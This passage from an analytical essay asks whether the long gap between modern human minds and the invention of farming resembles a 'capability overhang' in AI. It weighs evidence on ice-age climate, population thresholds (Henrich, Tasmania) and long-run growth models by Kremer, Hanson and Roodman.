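| Early African pigments and beads | 100,000 | 88,000 |
| Modern braincase shape, Neubauer and colleagues | 100,000–35,000 | 88,000–23,000 |
| Sudden change in behaviour, Klein | 50,000–40,000 | 38,000–28,000 |

If Klein is right, most of the longest lag disappears, because people before the mutation had less mental capacity to leave unused. The analogy with an overhang would still hold in a weaker form, since people would have lived with modern minds but no farms for well over a thousand generations.

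Gradual improvement in human minds would weaken the analogy more. If minds kept improving until farming began, the lag might have ended because they had finally become capable enough. The AI equivalent would be developers building a more capable model, rather than finding ways to use abilities an existing model already had. The fossil and genetic evidence doesn't require such a late improvement, and the shared abilities of long-separated populations count against it.

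### Learning and inventing

Even a very early date for the modern mind would not prove that the capacity for advanced technology came first, because the ability to learn a technology is different from the ability to invent it. Millions of students learn calculus, but hardly any of them could have invented it. A child born 100,000 years ago and raised today might well become an engineer, but that would not show that she and her relatives could have worked out how to farm, let alone build an engine, with nobody to teach them.

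The overhang reading requires people who could invent, not only learn from others. Before the first farms, there were no farmers to learn from, so a kinder climate would not have led to farming unless people could invent it. But the genetic argument starts from what living people can learn, so it dates only the capacity to learn. The two abilities might have evolved at different speeds. A species that evolved under the conditions Muthukrishna and colleagues found, with accurate copying and only moderate individual discovery, could become excellent at learning from others long before it became especially inventive.

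Early artefacts are better evidence of invention, since somebody had to be the first to pierce a shell or polish a bone point. But these inventions are modest compared with farming. Farming began separately in western Asia, China and Central America, which comes closer to supporting the overhang reading. The farmers in all three regions descended from the people who left Africa. Unless the minds of the populations in these regions later changed in parallel, those emigrants probably already had the capacity to invent farming. This supports only the 48,000-year lag, which is counted from the spread out of Africa. It also doesn't show how much the first farmers relied on knowledge of plants that earlier generations had built up and the emigrants could not have had.

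## What was the capacity waiting for?

Something kept people with modern minds from farming for tens of thousands of years. The main candidates are an unsuitable climate, too few people, and a lack of the earlier inventions and customs that farming builds on. Whether any of them produced an overhang depends on whether the missing condition was a switch, which the outside world supplies whatever people do, or a stock, which people have to build up themselves. An overhang needs a switch, because people gradually building up a stock could have used a little more of their mental capacity at each step.

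### Why an ice age might rule out farming

Climate is the obvious candidate for a switch, since nobody in prehistory could control it. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argue that farming was impossible during the last ice age, which ended about 11,600 years ago, and almost bound to develop in the Holocene, the warm period since then.

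Ice-age air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow less with less carbon dioxide. Many regions were also very dry. But the biggest problem for farming was probably that the climate kept changing. Ice cores from Greenland record abrupt warm and cold spells, some only a decade or two long. Sediments off California point to swings in water temperature of about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. It is still not clear which of these conditions did most to prevent farming.

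Such swings would have ruined harvests. Whole countries still lose something like 10% of their crops to bad weather. Floods or droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can feed a village through the winter, but not through several failed harvests in a row. Hunter-gatherers can cope with an unreliable climate by eating whatever is doing well that year, but farmers who depend on one or two crops can't.

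The climate swings would also have kept people from learning to farm. Many plants are low in protein or contain toxins, so people who live mainly on plants have to learn which ones to combine and how to cook them. They also have to reorganise the year's work around the harvest. Even in the Near East, one of the quickest cases, the change from ordinary hunting and gathering to farming villages took about 4,000 years. Ice-age climates changed faster than that, and the ranges of wild plants kept shifting before anyone could specialise in them.

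Events in the Near East at the end of the ice age provide a rough test. During a warm spell from about 14,500 to 12,900 years ago, a people known as the Natufians lived in settled villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. Then the cold returned for about 1,300 years, and they went back to a more mobile life. After the climate warmed again, people in the region domesticated the same plants. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell, so a shortage of it probably didn't cause the return to a more mobile life.

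Other archaeologists think the Natufians first tried growing plants because the cold spell had made wild food scarce. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger object that about 15 similar cold spells earlier in the ice age did not lead to farming anywhere. This is a good objection to the claim that hardship alone led to farming, but it is weaker if the Natufians responded differently because they already had villages and harvesting skills that earlier people lacked.

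### Separate starts, close together

The strongest evidence for climate is that all seven fairly well-understood cases of independent plant domestication began in the Holocene. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger list them as the Near East, north China, south China, sub-Saharan Africa, the south-central Andes, central Mexico and the eastern United States. New Guinea and Amazonia are less certain cases. The crops differ from place to place, and none of the seven seems to have had farming neighbours when it started. In eastern North America, for example, people were growing sunflowers, squash and marsh elder about 6,000 years ago, some 4,000 years before maize reached them from Mexico.

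If climate made no difference and farming was equally likely to start at any time in the past 60,000 years, each start would have about a 19% chance of falling in the last 11,600 years. The chance that all seven did would be about one in 100,000. This figure makes the timing look too unlikely, because people reached the Americas only late in the ice age, so the three American centres had little opportunity to start earlier. For the other four, the chance is about one in 700.

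Gradualists can reply that farming became likely only late, because each population may have been building up the necessary knowledge since people left Africa. But populations would have had to build it up at nearly the same speed to start farming at such similar times after so long a wait. After the ice age, populations developed at very different speeds. People in California and Australia began to rely heavily on plants only within the last 5,000 years or so, and they had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived. If speeds had differed that much throughout the ice age, the fastest populations should have started farming long before it ended, and a shared outside obstacle explains why none did.

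Archaeologists are also unlikely to have missed successful farming during the ice age. Farmers can get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers can, so their numbers grow and they tend to displace or absorb their neighbours. Farming spread from the Near East to the Atlantic coast of Europe in about 4,000 years. If it had taken hold even once on a large landmass during the ice age, it should have left plenty of evidence.

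Climate does not explain the delays after the ice age, though. People in eastern North America started farming more than 5,000 years after the climate improved. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger offer several possible reasons. Eurasia is the largest landmass, so it had more groups that could learn from one another, and the region around the Mediterranean had unusually many large-seeded grasses suitable for domestication. New customs may also have taken longer to develop in some places than in others.

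### The earlier warm period

About 130,000 years ago, the last warm period before the Holocene began. Archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that time, or even of the intensive plant gathering that usually comes before it. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger think people then were very likely mentally and culturally incapable of developing farming. Their view fits Klein's late date for the modern mind, but it is hard to reconcile with the genetic evidence that the capacity to learn modern technology may be at least 240,000 years old, unless the capacity to invent farming came much later.

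Their other explanation is that the earlier warm period was less stable, but the records conflict. One Greenland core suggests that the climate varied more then than in the Holocene, but a second core from nearby does not match it for that period. Some other records indicate that the climate was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. Carbon dioxide also stayed high for about 20,000 years, so a shortage can't have been the obstacle.

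Ten thousand stable years would have been more than twice as long as the Near East later needed. If there was such a stretch, people must have lacked something other than a good climate, whether mental capacity, a large enough population or knowledge. Climate can therefore explain the 48,000-year lag, all of which fell within the ice age, much better than it explains the longer lags that start with the earliest fossils.

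The same history is relevant to a popular claim in discussions of AI, that humans are the least intelligent species that could have developed advanced technology. The argument is that technology advances much faster than brains evolve, so a species should develop advanced technology almost as soon as it can, before evolution has had time to make it much smarter.

This assumes that intelligence was the last missing condition. If the ice age was preventing farming, people could have become intelligent enough at any point during it and kept evolving until it ended. It is also unlikely that populations on several continents each crossed the same mental threshold within a few thousand years. Defenders can point out that the ice age lasted only about 100,000 years, while our ancestors' brains had been growing for millions, so we may still be close to the minimum. That is possible, but it doesn't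 help the case for an overhang, because a species that takes off as soon as it can has little unused capacity.

### Did crowding force people to farm?

Population could have mattered because crowding forced people to find new sources of food, or because larger numbers helped them improve and keep their skills.

Mark Cohen argued for crowding in 1977. He thought that the world's population rose slowly for thousands of years until hunting and gathering could no longer feed everyone. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger reply that populations grow far too quickly for such a long build-up. They use a standard equation for growth on limited land:

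dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

where P is population density, K is the density the land can support and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If r is 1% a year, a population that starts at 1% of K reaches 99% of it in about 920 years. Even 10,000 people spreading across the whole Old World would fill it in about 1,400 years, assuming that each square kilometre could support one hunter-gatherer.

If so, people were under pressure from crowding for most of the ice age, so crowding cannot explain why they started farming when they did. The number of people would also have depended mainly on the climate and on how well they could get food. A harsh climate or poor methods of getting food could keep a population small for tens of thousands of years, but slow breeding could not.

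### Henrich's threshold

Larger populations could still have mattered by making skills easier to preserve and improve. Henrich (2004) calculates how many people this would take in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Copies also vary by an amount β, so a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment.

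The average change in skill from one generation to the next has two parts:

1. The best of N people is better than the average person by β ln N. Everyone copies the best person, so learners start with this advantage.
2. Learners then lose some skill through imperfect copying. The most likely loss is α, but a few very good copies pull the average up by 0.577β, so the average loss is α − 0.577β. (This follows from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses for the results of copying.)

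Subtracting the loss from the advantage gives:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if this is above zero, which requires N to be greater than

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill with α/β = 7, the threshold N* is about 616 learners. For a harder skill with α/β = 9, it is about 4,550. The equation gives these changes per generation, measured in units of β:

| Learners (N) | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
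|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.21 | −2.21 |
| 616 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |

Crossing the threshold doesn't set off a jump in skill. The change in skill per generation can also be written as β ln(N/N*), which is zero at the threshold and rises gradually above it. A population 10% over the threshold gains only about 0.1β per generation, and each doubling of the number of learners adds another 0.69β to that gain. The model can therefore explain why people might go without a difficult skill for a very long time, but it doesn't predict a burst once there are enough of them. A burst would need something more, such as better skills feeding many more people, who then improve those skills faster.

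### Tasmania

Henrich estimates that about 800 of Tasmania's 4,000 people would have counted as learners for a given skill, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not do that kind of work. Under the equation, 800 learners would improve any skill whose α/β is below about 7.3 and gradually lose harder ones.

The archaeology broadly fits the model. Stone tools improved a little over the period of isolation. At Rocky Cape, though, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools had disappeared by 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools and other equipment, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. But nobody has measured α or β for any of these skills, so the evidence shows only that the model gets the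 direction of change right, which is a fairly easy test.

The loss of fishing, probably the most famous part of the story, is less certain. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, but Everett Bassett has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that later layers contain seal bones but no fish bones. He adds that his argument still works if Tasmanians never fished, because they would have failed to develop a skill that most people on cool coasts had.

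Other archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their climate. Henrich tests this by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The Fuegians lived in a colder place and, like the Tasmanians, lived on seals, birds and shellfish, yet they used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. There were at least twice as many of them, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich also points to the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest tools for getting food. The Tiwi are weaker evidence than Tierra del Fuego, because foragers in the tropics tend to have simpler tools anyway.

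### How much did numbers matter?

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas adapted Henrich's model in 2009 to explain why complex tools and symbolic objects became common at different times in different regions. In their version, children first learn from a parent and may then learn from somebody more skilled. Larger populations maintained more skill in their simulations, much as in Henrich's model. This could help explain the patchy early record of beads and pigments.

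Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both models. They argue that the models fail if everyone copies only their parents or does what most people do, because population size then makes no difference to skill. They cite several studies of small societies in which people learned mainly from their parents.

In reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, point out that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If a share p of learning comes from the most skilled person and the rest from parents, the equation becomes

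change in average skill = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero. This version assumes children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the threshold rises, but not enormously. For example, if half the learners copy the best person, that half must number about 616 for the easier skill to keep improving, so at most about 1,230 learners are needed in total.

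This part of the reply is convincing, because the effect disappears only if people almost never look beyond their parents for someone better to learn from. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that people in small societies do. Aka foragers, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans as well as from their parents.

Vaesen and colleagues make a stronger case when they question what happens after skills decline. They imagine a population that catches 100 fish a day with nets until disease kills some of its members, and then catches only 90. Henrich's account of Tasmania assumes that people in this position switch to a simpler method. But with fewer people to feed, 90 fish might be enough. People could also practise more, eat other foods or trade with their neighbours. A fall in population therefore makes the loss of a skill possible but not inevitable.

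The two sides also disagree about the evidence from living and recent societies. Critics cite several studies that found no significant relationship between a society's population and the complexity of its tools. Henrich and colleagues answer that these studies should have counted all the people who share information, because a small band that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a very large network. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Archaeologists rarely know how many people a prehistoric group exchanged ideas with, so a supporter could explain any small group with elaborate tools by assuming it was well connected.

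Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. In several experiments, larger or better-connected groups built up more skill at an unfamiliar task, and some experiments reproduced the losses that Henrich had predicted for small groups. These results show that a group's size and connections can affect its skill, but not how strong the effect was over thousands of years of prehistory.

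The theory continues to have supporters despite the criticism. In the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) still gives population size a key role and uses Tasmania as a well-known example of cultural loss. But Derex also co-wrote the reply to Vaesen, so the entry is not evidence that the critics have changed their minds.

### Knowledge, villages and customs

Farmers also depended on earlier inventions. At Jarmo, a farming village in what is now Iraq, people processed grain 9,000 years ago with much the same tools that hunter-gatherers had used on wild seeds 2,000 years earlier. Robert Braidwood, who excavated Jarmo, suggested that people had to get to know their local plants very well before they could domesticate them.

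Familiarity with plants is a clear example of a missing condition that people had to build up themselves. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger agree that it came before farming, but they don't think it explains the whole wait. If people had been moving steadily towards farming since they first had modern minds, there should be signs of progress through the later ice age. There are hardly any for about 30,000 years, and then farming develops in the Near East within about 4,000 years.

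People knew something about using plants during the ice age. At Ohalo II, a camp on the Sea of Galilee, they ate a lot of plant food. The basic tools for processing plants existed at least 10,000 years before the Holocene, but grinding stones and small chipped tools became much more common and varied only after about 15,000 years ago, when the climate began improving. People seem to have had a small stock of useful knowledge that they could not expand much while the climate kept changing.

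Renfrew gives settled life a large role in his answer to the paradox. People who stay in one place can keep more possessions than they can carry, which gives them a use for conventions such as property and money. On this view, the mind was ready, but some of the ideas behind civilisation made little sense until people had changed how they lived.

This helps explain how villages led to cities, but settling down did not reliably lead to farming. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages by 11,000 years ago and made huge amounts of pottery, yet the first clear evidence that they domesticated plants comes about 8,000 years later. People in Mexico, by contrast, seem to have grown squash by about 10,000 years ago while still moving from place to place to hunt and gather. Settled life also needs its own explanation, since people can stay in one place only if they can find enough food nearby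 all year. In the Near East, at least, the Natufians settled when the climate improved and moved again when it got worse.

Customs could hold people back even after they had crops. Hunter-gatherers often protect themselves against bad luck by sharing food, but this helps less in a farming village, where a bad harvest can hit every household at once. Farmers can reduce this risk by planting in several separate places. The Huron of North America, who both farmed and hunted, seem never to have fully switched to this approach, and they suffered frequent and severe food shortages.

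People also did not always adopt farming when they had the chance. Maize had reached what is now the American Southwest by about 4,000 years ago, and farmers there learned to irrigate it. Maize never spread west into the parts of California with a Mediterranean climate, although similar irrigation later worked there with modest changes.

The institutions of large societies took longer still to develop. Richerson and Boyd contrast the small groups of our distant ancestors, who cooperated mainly with relatives and with people who returned favours, with today's huge societies. Even in a favourable climate, nobody at the end of the ice age could have introduced all the institutions that make such societies work.

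### Switch or stock?

The end of the ice age acted as a switch, because people could not bring it about and it removed an obstacle to farming for populations that had no contact with one another. This conclusion is fairly secure for the 48,000 years after people left Africa, but much less so for earlier periods, because the warm spell 130,000 years ago did not lead to farming.

Population was mostly a stock, but it depended on other things: apart from improvements in climate, it could grow only if people got more food from the land. If small populations did hold skills back, Henrich's equation implies that skills would have improved slowly at first once there were enough people.

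Inventions, customs and institutions were plainly a stock, but people had to build up most of it after the climate improved, which weakens the case for an overhang. The ice age had kept them from learning to farm. When it ended, they could start learning, but they did not yet have a complete knowledge of farming to put to use.

The Natufians may be a small exception. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger suggest that the Natufians kept some of their earlier tools and customs through the last cold spell, and that this gave the Near East a head start when the warmth returned. If so, people had useful knowledge that they couldn't fully use until the cold ended. But they had built it up during a warm spell of about 1,600 years, a small part of the 48,000-year lag.

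## Once the conditions came, was the release sudden?

The end of the ice age removed an obstacle to farming on several continents. If people had much unused ability, their technology should then have advanced quickly. Whether it did depends a good deal on how one measures time.

### From farms to factories

The table gives rounded dates for the earliest well-known cases and counts 25 years to a generation.

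| Step | Years ago | Years after farming | Generations after farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First farms, western Asia | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Copper smelting | 7,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| First cities, Mesopotamia | 6,000 | 6,000 | 240 |
| Writing | 5,000 | 7,000 | 280 |
| Iron in wide use | 3,000 | 9,000 | 360 |
| Steam-powered industry, Britain | 250 | 11,750 | 470 |

The release was sudden on an evolutionary timescale but slow on the scale of a human lifetime. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees five or six million years ago, and the whole sequence fits into the last 0.2% of that time. But a 70-year life covered only about 1% of the time between the first farms and writing, and most people probably used much the same tools all their lives as their grandparents had.

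The gaps between steps did not shrink steadily, either. Steam power arrived 4,750 years after writing, almost as long as the gap between farming and smelting. Some of the delays make sense if each invention needed earlier ones. For instance, smelters had to make fires hotter than any cooking fire, and they probably learned how from potters.

In some places, though, farming did bring rapid change. Archaeologists estimate how populations grew by counting radiocarbon dates from each period, since more people leave more charcoal and bone. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) checked this method against cemeteries, where a larger share of young skeletons points to a higher birth rate. Both kinds of evidence showed faster growth after farming reached Europe. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and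 comparing demographic growth models*, population growth changed considerably about 100 years, or four generations, after rice farming began. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that the population of the central Mediterranean grew from about 8,100 years ago, peaked some 600 years later and then declined for about a thousand years.

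A sharp rise followed by a slump is roughly what an overhang should produce. But all these places got farming from elsewhere, using crops and methods that other people had already developed. In the Near East, where nobody had farmers to copy, the change to farming took about 4,000 years. So the quick releases happened where knowledge was the missing condition and arrived more or less complete. They were also increases in population, which is not the same as a burst of invention.

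### Counting the lag in person-years

The lag looks shorter if we measure it in person-years, each of which is one year of one person's life. If the world's population averaged 1 million over 290,000 years, the lag contained 2.9 × 10¹¹ person-years. The 8.2 billion people now alive live that many in about 35 years. If the average was only 100,000, they need about three and a half years.

Nobody counted ice-age populations, so both averages are guesses. Kremer uses estimates of 1 million people in 300,000 BC, 3.3 million in 25,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, which include other human species. In *The scope of human experience* (2023), Fabiano and Clare multiply estimated births by life expectancy. They get about 318 billion person-years between 190,000 and 8000 BC, which is less than 9% of all the years people have ever lived.

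| Population estimate | Person-years in the lag | Time for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 100,000 | 29 billion | 3.5 years |
| Average of 1 million | 290 billion | 35 years |
| Fabiano and Clare, from 190,000 BC | 318 billion | 39 years |
| Kremer, from 300,000 BC, with steady growth between his dates | 590 billion | 72 years |

The figure in the third row is probably too low. The number of births that Fabiano and Clare use for 50,000 to 8000 BC implies an average population of under 1 million, but in their table the population rises from 2 million to 5 million over the same period. Correcting this would add about 100 billion person-years.

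Climate models show roughly how uncertain these figures are. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* estimates that Europe's climate could have supported about 117,500 people 21,000 years ago, with a range from 28,300 to 625,000. A world average of 100,000 therefore looks low for the late ice age, though it might fit a time when our species lived mainly in Africa. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* estimates that Australia and New Guinea could have supported at most 6.3 to 6.5 million people, more than Kremer allows for the whole world. Both papers estimate how many people the land could have fed, so the real populations may have been much smaller.

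If the population averaged 3 million over the shorter, 48,000-year lag, people would have lived a total of 144 billion person-years in that time. Today's population lives that many in less than 18 years.

This makes the lag much less puzzling. A few million people scattered over several continents had far less combined time for discovery than the length of the wait suggests. But today's population, stripped of its knowledge, might need more than 35 years to invent farming, because many experiments take a fixed time however many people are alive. A grower gets one harvest a year in most climates, so 35 years allow about 35 rounds of choosing the best seed and planting it again, while the lag allowed hundreds of thousands.

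Limited contact and lost knowledge had the opposite effect. A forager might have met a few hundred people in a lifetime, and separate groups must often have made the same discovery without knowing it. Groups also lost knowledge, as the Tasmanians did with bone tools, and somebody had to discover it again. A prehistoric person-year therefore probably added less to human knowledge than one in a connected world would, even if people in both started with the same knowledge.

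Population size alone can't explain the timing either. On Kremer's population figures, people lived through about 590 billion person-years before 10,000 BC, 38 billion between then and 3000 BC, and 680 billion between 3000 BC and AD 1750. If each person-year had the same chance of producing an important invention, people should have made about a fifteenth as many in the 7,000 years after 10,000 BC as in all the time before. In those 7,000 years they developed farming, smelting, cities and writing. Earlier people had invented sewing, boats and the bow, but the comparison still suggests that people became much more inventive per head after the ice age, whether because of the climate, settled life or what they had already learned.

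### Growth with no trigger

Kremer's equation, in which the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, needs no release at all. He derives it in four steps:

1. Output depends on technology A and population P, with a fixed amount of land. Kremer writes it as Y = A × P^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Each extra worker adds less than the one before, so income per person falls as the land fills up.
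2. Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Each level of technology therefore supports one size of population, which is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If 1 − α is one-third, doubling A allows eight times as many people.
3. Everybody has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use the result. Technology therefore grows at a rate of hP, where h measures how inventive each person is.
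4. By step 2, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Its growth rate is therefore hP/(1 − α), or 3hP if 1 − α is one-third.

In the model, growth still accelerates, though less sharply, under the weaker assumption that each idea adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population.

If the model is right, the growth rate divided by the population should be about the same in every period. The table shows this ratio for a selection of Kremer's figures, scaled so that the value for 300,000 BC is 1.

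| From | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth rate ÷ population (300,000 BC = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.00044% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 2.6 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 15 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 23 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 6.3 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.7 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 1.2 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.5 |

The two ends agree well, considering that the population grew about three-thousandfold between them. The model does badly in the middle, where population grew many times faster between 5000 and 1000 BC than its size would predict, and then growth slowed. An overhang should produce this pattern, but the surge started more than 4,000 years after the ice age ended.

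Kremer's main statistical test gives this misfit little weight because it compares absolute differences in growth rates, and an error of 0.07 percentage points in 4000 BC is tiny beside modern growth of 1% or 2%. The misfit therefore has little effect on the finding, in one version of the test, that population size accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Kremer does find signs of a break at 200 BC in one version, and he suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may have added to early growth.

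The break may also come from the assumptions of the people who compiled the figures. Most of the figures are from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer notes that they seem to have pictured population rising after a great invention such as farming and then levelling off. If they used that picture to fill gaps in the evidence, the figures would show a surge after farming whether or not one happened.

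### One mode after another

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth came in separate stages. His 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits world output over the past two million years with three "growth modes". Within each mode, output doubles in a fixed time, and growth speeds up only when a faster mode takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
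| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output doubles about 140 times as fast as farming output. Hanson's model includes a setting for how abruptly one mode of growth gives way to the next. In his best fit, the change to farming is sharp and the change to industry is gradual. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming complemented each other.

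Even a sharp change of this kind could take thousands of years. Suppose farming made up 1% of the world economy and doubled every 909 years, while hunting hardly grew. Farming would need between six and seven doublings, or about 6,000 years, to match hunting. For most of that time it would barely affect world growth. This could explain why growth surged around 5000 BC, so long after the first farms. The surge doesn't independently confirm a break, however, because Hanson and Kremer rely on the same atlas for this period.

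Hanson's model misses the data by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single accelerating curve. It also has more numbers to adjust, so a closer fit is not surprising. Its predictions have done less well. World output took 19 years to double up to 2019, about three times the model's 6.3 years. Hanson calculated that if industry lasted through as many doublings as hunting or farming had, another mode would arrive in 1976 or 1996. He also estimated that output in such a mode would double every one to three weeks, but two earlier transitions are very little evidence for that estimate.

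The model does not explain why a faster mode did not start sooner. Hanson suggests that each mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level, much as Henrich's hardest skills needed a minimum number of learners. If so, slow growth in the old mode would eventually meet the requirement for the new one. Roodman objects that without such a requirement, the equations, taken literally, imply that the seeds of every later economic revolution were present at the very beginning.

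### How much weight can the early figures bear?

Both models may be fitted to numbers that nobody really knows. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. The apparent surge after 5000 BC falls almost entirely within that period, so it is poor evidence for a sudden release. The smoother parts of the record are likewise poor evidence for steady acceleration.

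Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single change from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates how much of early growth came from innovation.

A plausible error in one population estimate could reverse the trend. In Kremer's figures, population grew 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 1,800-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but it grew only about 42-fold, so growth must have sped up. If 340 million people were alive in AD 1, rather than 170 million, population would have grown 85-fold over those 10,000 years, compared with 31-fold at the later rate, so growth would have slowed down. An error of that size is quite possible, because only a few empires took censuses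 at the time.

Paul Christiano accepted much of this in his reply to the essay but drew a different conclusion. He argued that if the early data are worthless, they cannot count against continuous acceleration either, and that acceleration is a simpler idea than several separate jumps. He also pointed out that the more reliable figures since 1500 fit acceleration much better than they fit a few fixed growth rates. Garfinkel would include those centuries in his one-off change, so the figures do not show which view is right.

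David Roodman, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added chance to the accelerating model. He fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Real output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. The old problem remains despite this close fit, because his starting figure for output is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each.

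The model does worse for the industrial period, even though the data are better. When Roodman used only data up to 1700, real output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when he included data up to the previous date in the series. Since 1990, output has been lower than predicted. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, so smooth acceleration does not fully explain even the best-documented takeoff in history.

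His simulations also show that chance alone can shift the takeoff by 8,000 years, so the length of a wait may mean little. In a sample of 20 economies that started with the same resources and followed the same rules, one took off before 3000 BC, while others had still not done so by AD 5000.

### Slow for ages, then explosive

Progress need not be gradual even if accumulating knowledge sets its pace, though gradualists often reason that it must be. In Kremer's equation, for example, the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. Population would therefore reach infinity at a definite date, and at any earlier time the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left.

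| Years left | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 50,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 years |
| 100 | 1% | 50 years |
| 10 | 10% | 5 years |

Ideas limit growth in every row. The rule never changes and no outside event intervenes, yet someone looking back from 1,000 years before the end would see tens of thousands of years of near-stagnation and would probably expect it to continue. The steep rise at the end isn't evidence of an overhang either.

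A more detailed model behaves similarly. Roodman simulated an economy that begins with many people and primitive technology, and reinvests part of its output in workers, equipment, skills and ideas. Population falls at first, and the economy then seems almost static for a very long time before growing without limit within a few centuries. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output shot up and then collapsed. Open Philanthropy therefore treats the infinities in such models as a sign of instability rather than a forecast.

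Invention can also speed up without any growth in population. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes improving a tool from using a new physical effect. A chimpanzee can sharpen a branch with its teeth, but biting crushes the fibres, so even perfect technique soon reaches a limit. A stone edge gets past that limit, and hardening the tip in a fire gets past the next. Progress may stall for a long time until somebody finds another effect.

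Each new effect can also combine with the old ones. Ten effects make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Most pairs are useless, and making one work takes time and effort, but the number of things worth trying can grow much faster than the number of things people know. Derex gives the example of natural glue, which is of little use until people have spears and stone points to attach to them. The glue is a small overhang, but overhangs like this depend on people having accumulated the other parts.

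The feedback between people and ideas eventually weakened. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the population trend and forecast, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, because people who become rich enough tend to have fewer children. Output kept growing, but the number of possible inventors no longer grew in proportion.

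The speed of progress therefore depends on which input limits it and how quickly that input can grow. If the number of inventors is fixed and each adds the same amount of knowledge every year, knowledge grows in a straight line. If the number of inventors grows by a fixed percentage each year, knowledge eventually does too. Growth can keep accelerating only if progress supplies more of whatever is scarce. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes this condition as increasing returns to inputs that an economy can accumulate.

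Critics object that the condition is delicate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that, in the models behind such forecasts, output accelerates towards infinity if returns are slightly increasing, but growth eventually settles down if they are slightly diminishing. This is a serious objection to predictions of infinite growth, but it matters less over a limited period. Suppose an economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, and output rises with the 1.1 power of its inputs. By the time its inputs are a thousand times larger, their growth rate will have doubled. If the power is 0.9, their growth rate will have halved, but they will still have increased a thousandfold.

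For most of history, the scarce input was people, who take about two decades to raise and teach. Even with plenty of food, the human population can hardly grow by more than a few percent a year. That limit would not apply to AI workers that developers could copy, although some other input might then become scarce.

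## Did the human jump come from a waste of learning that AI training does not share?
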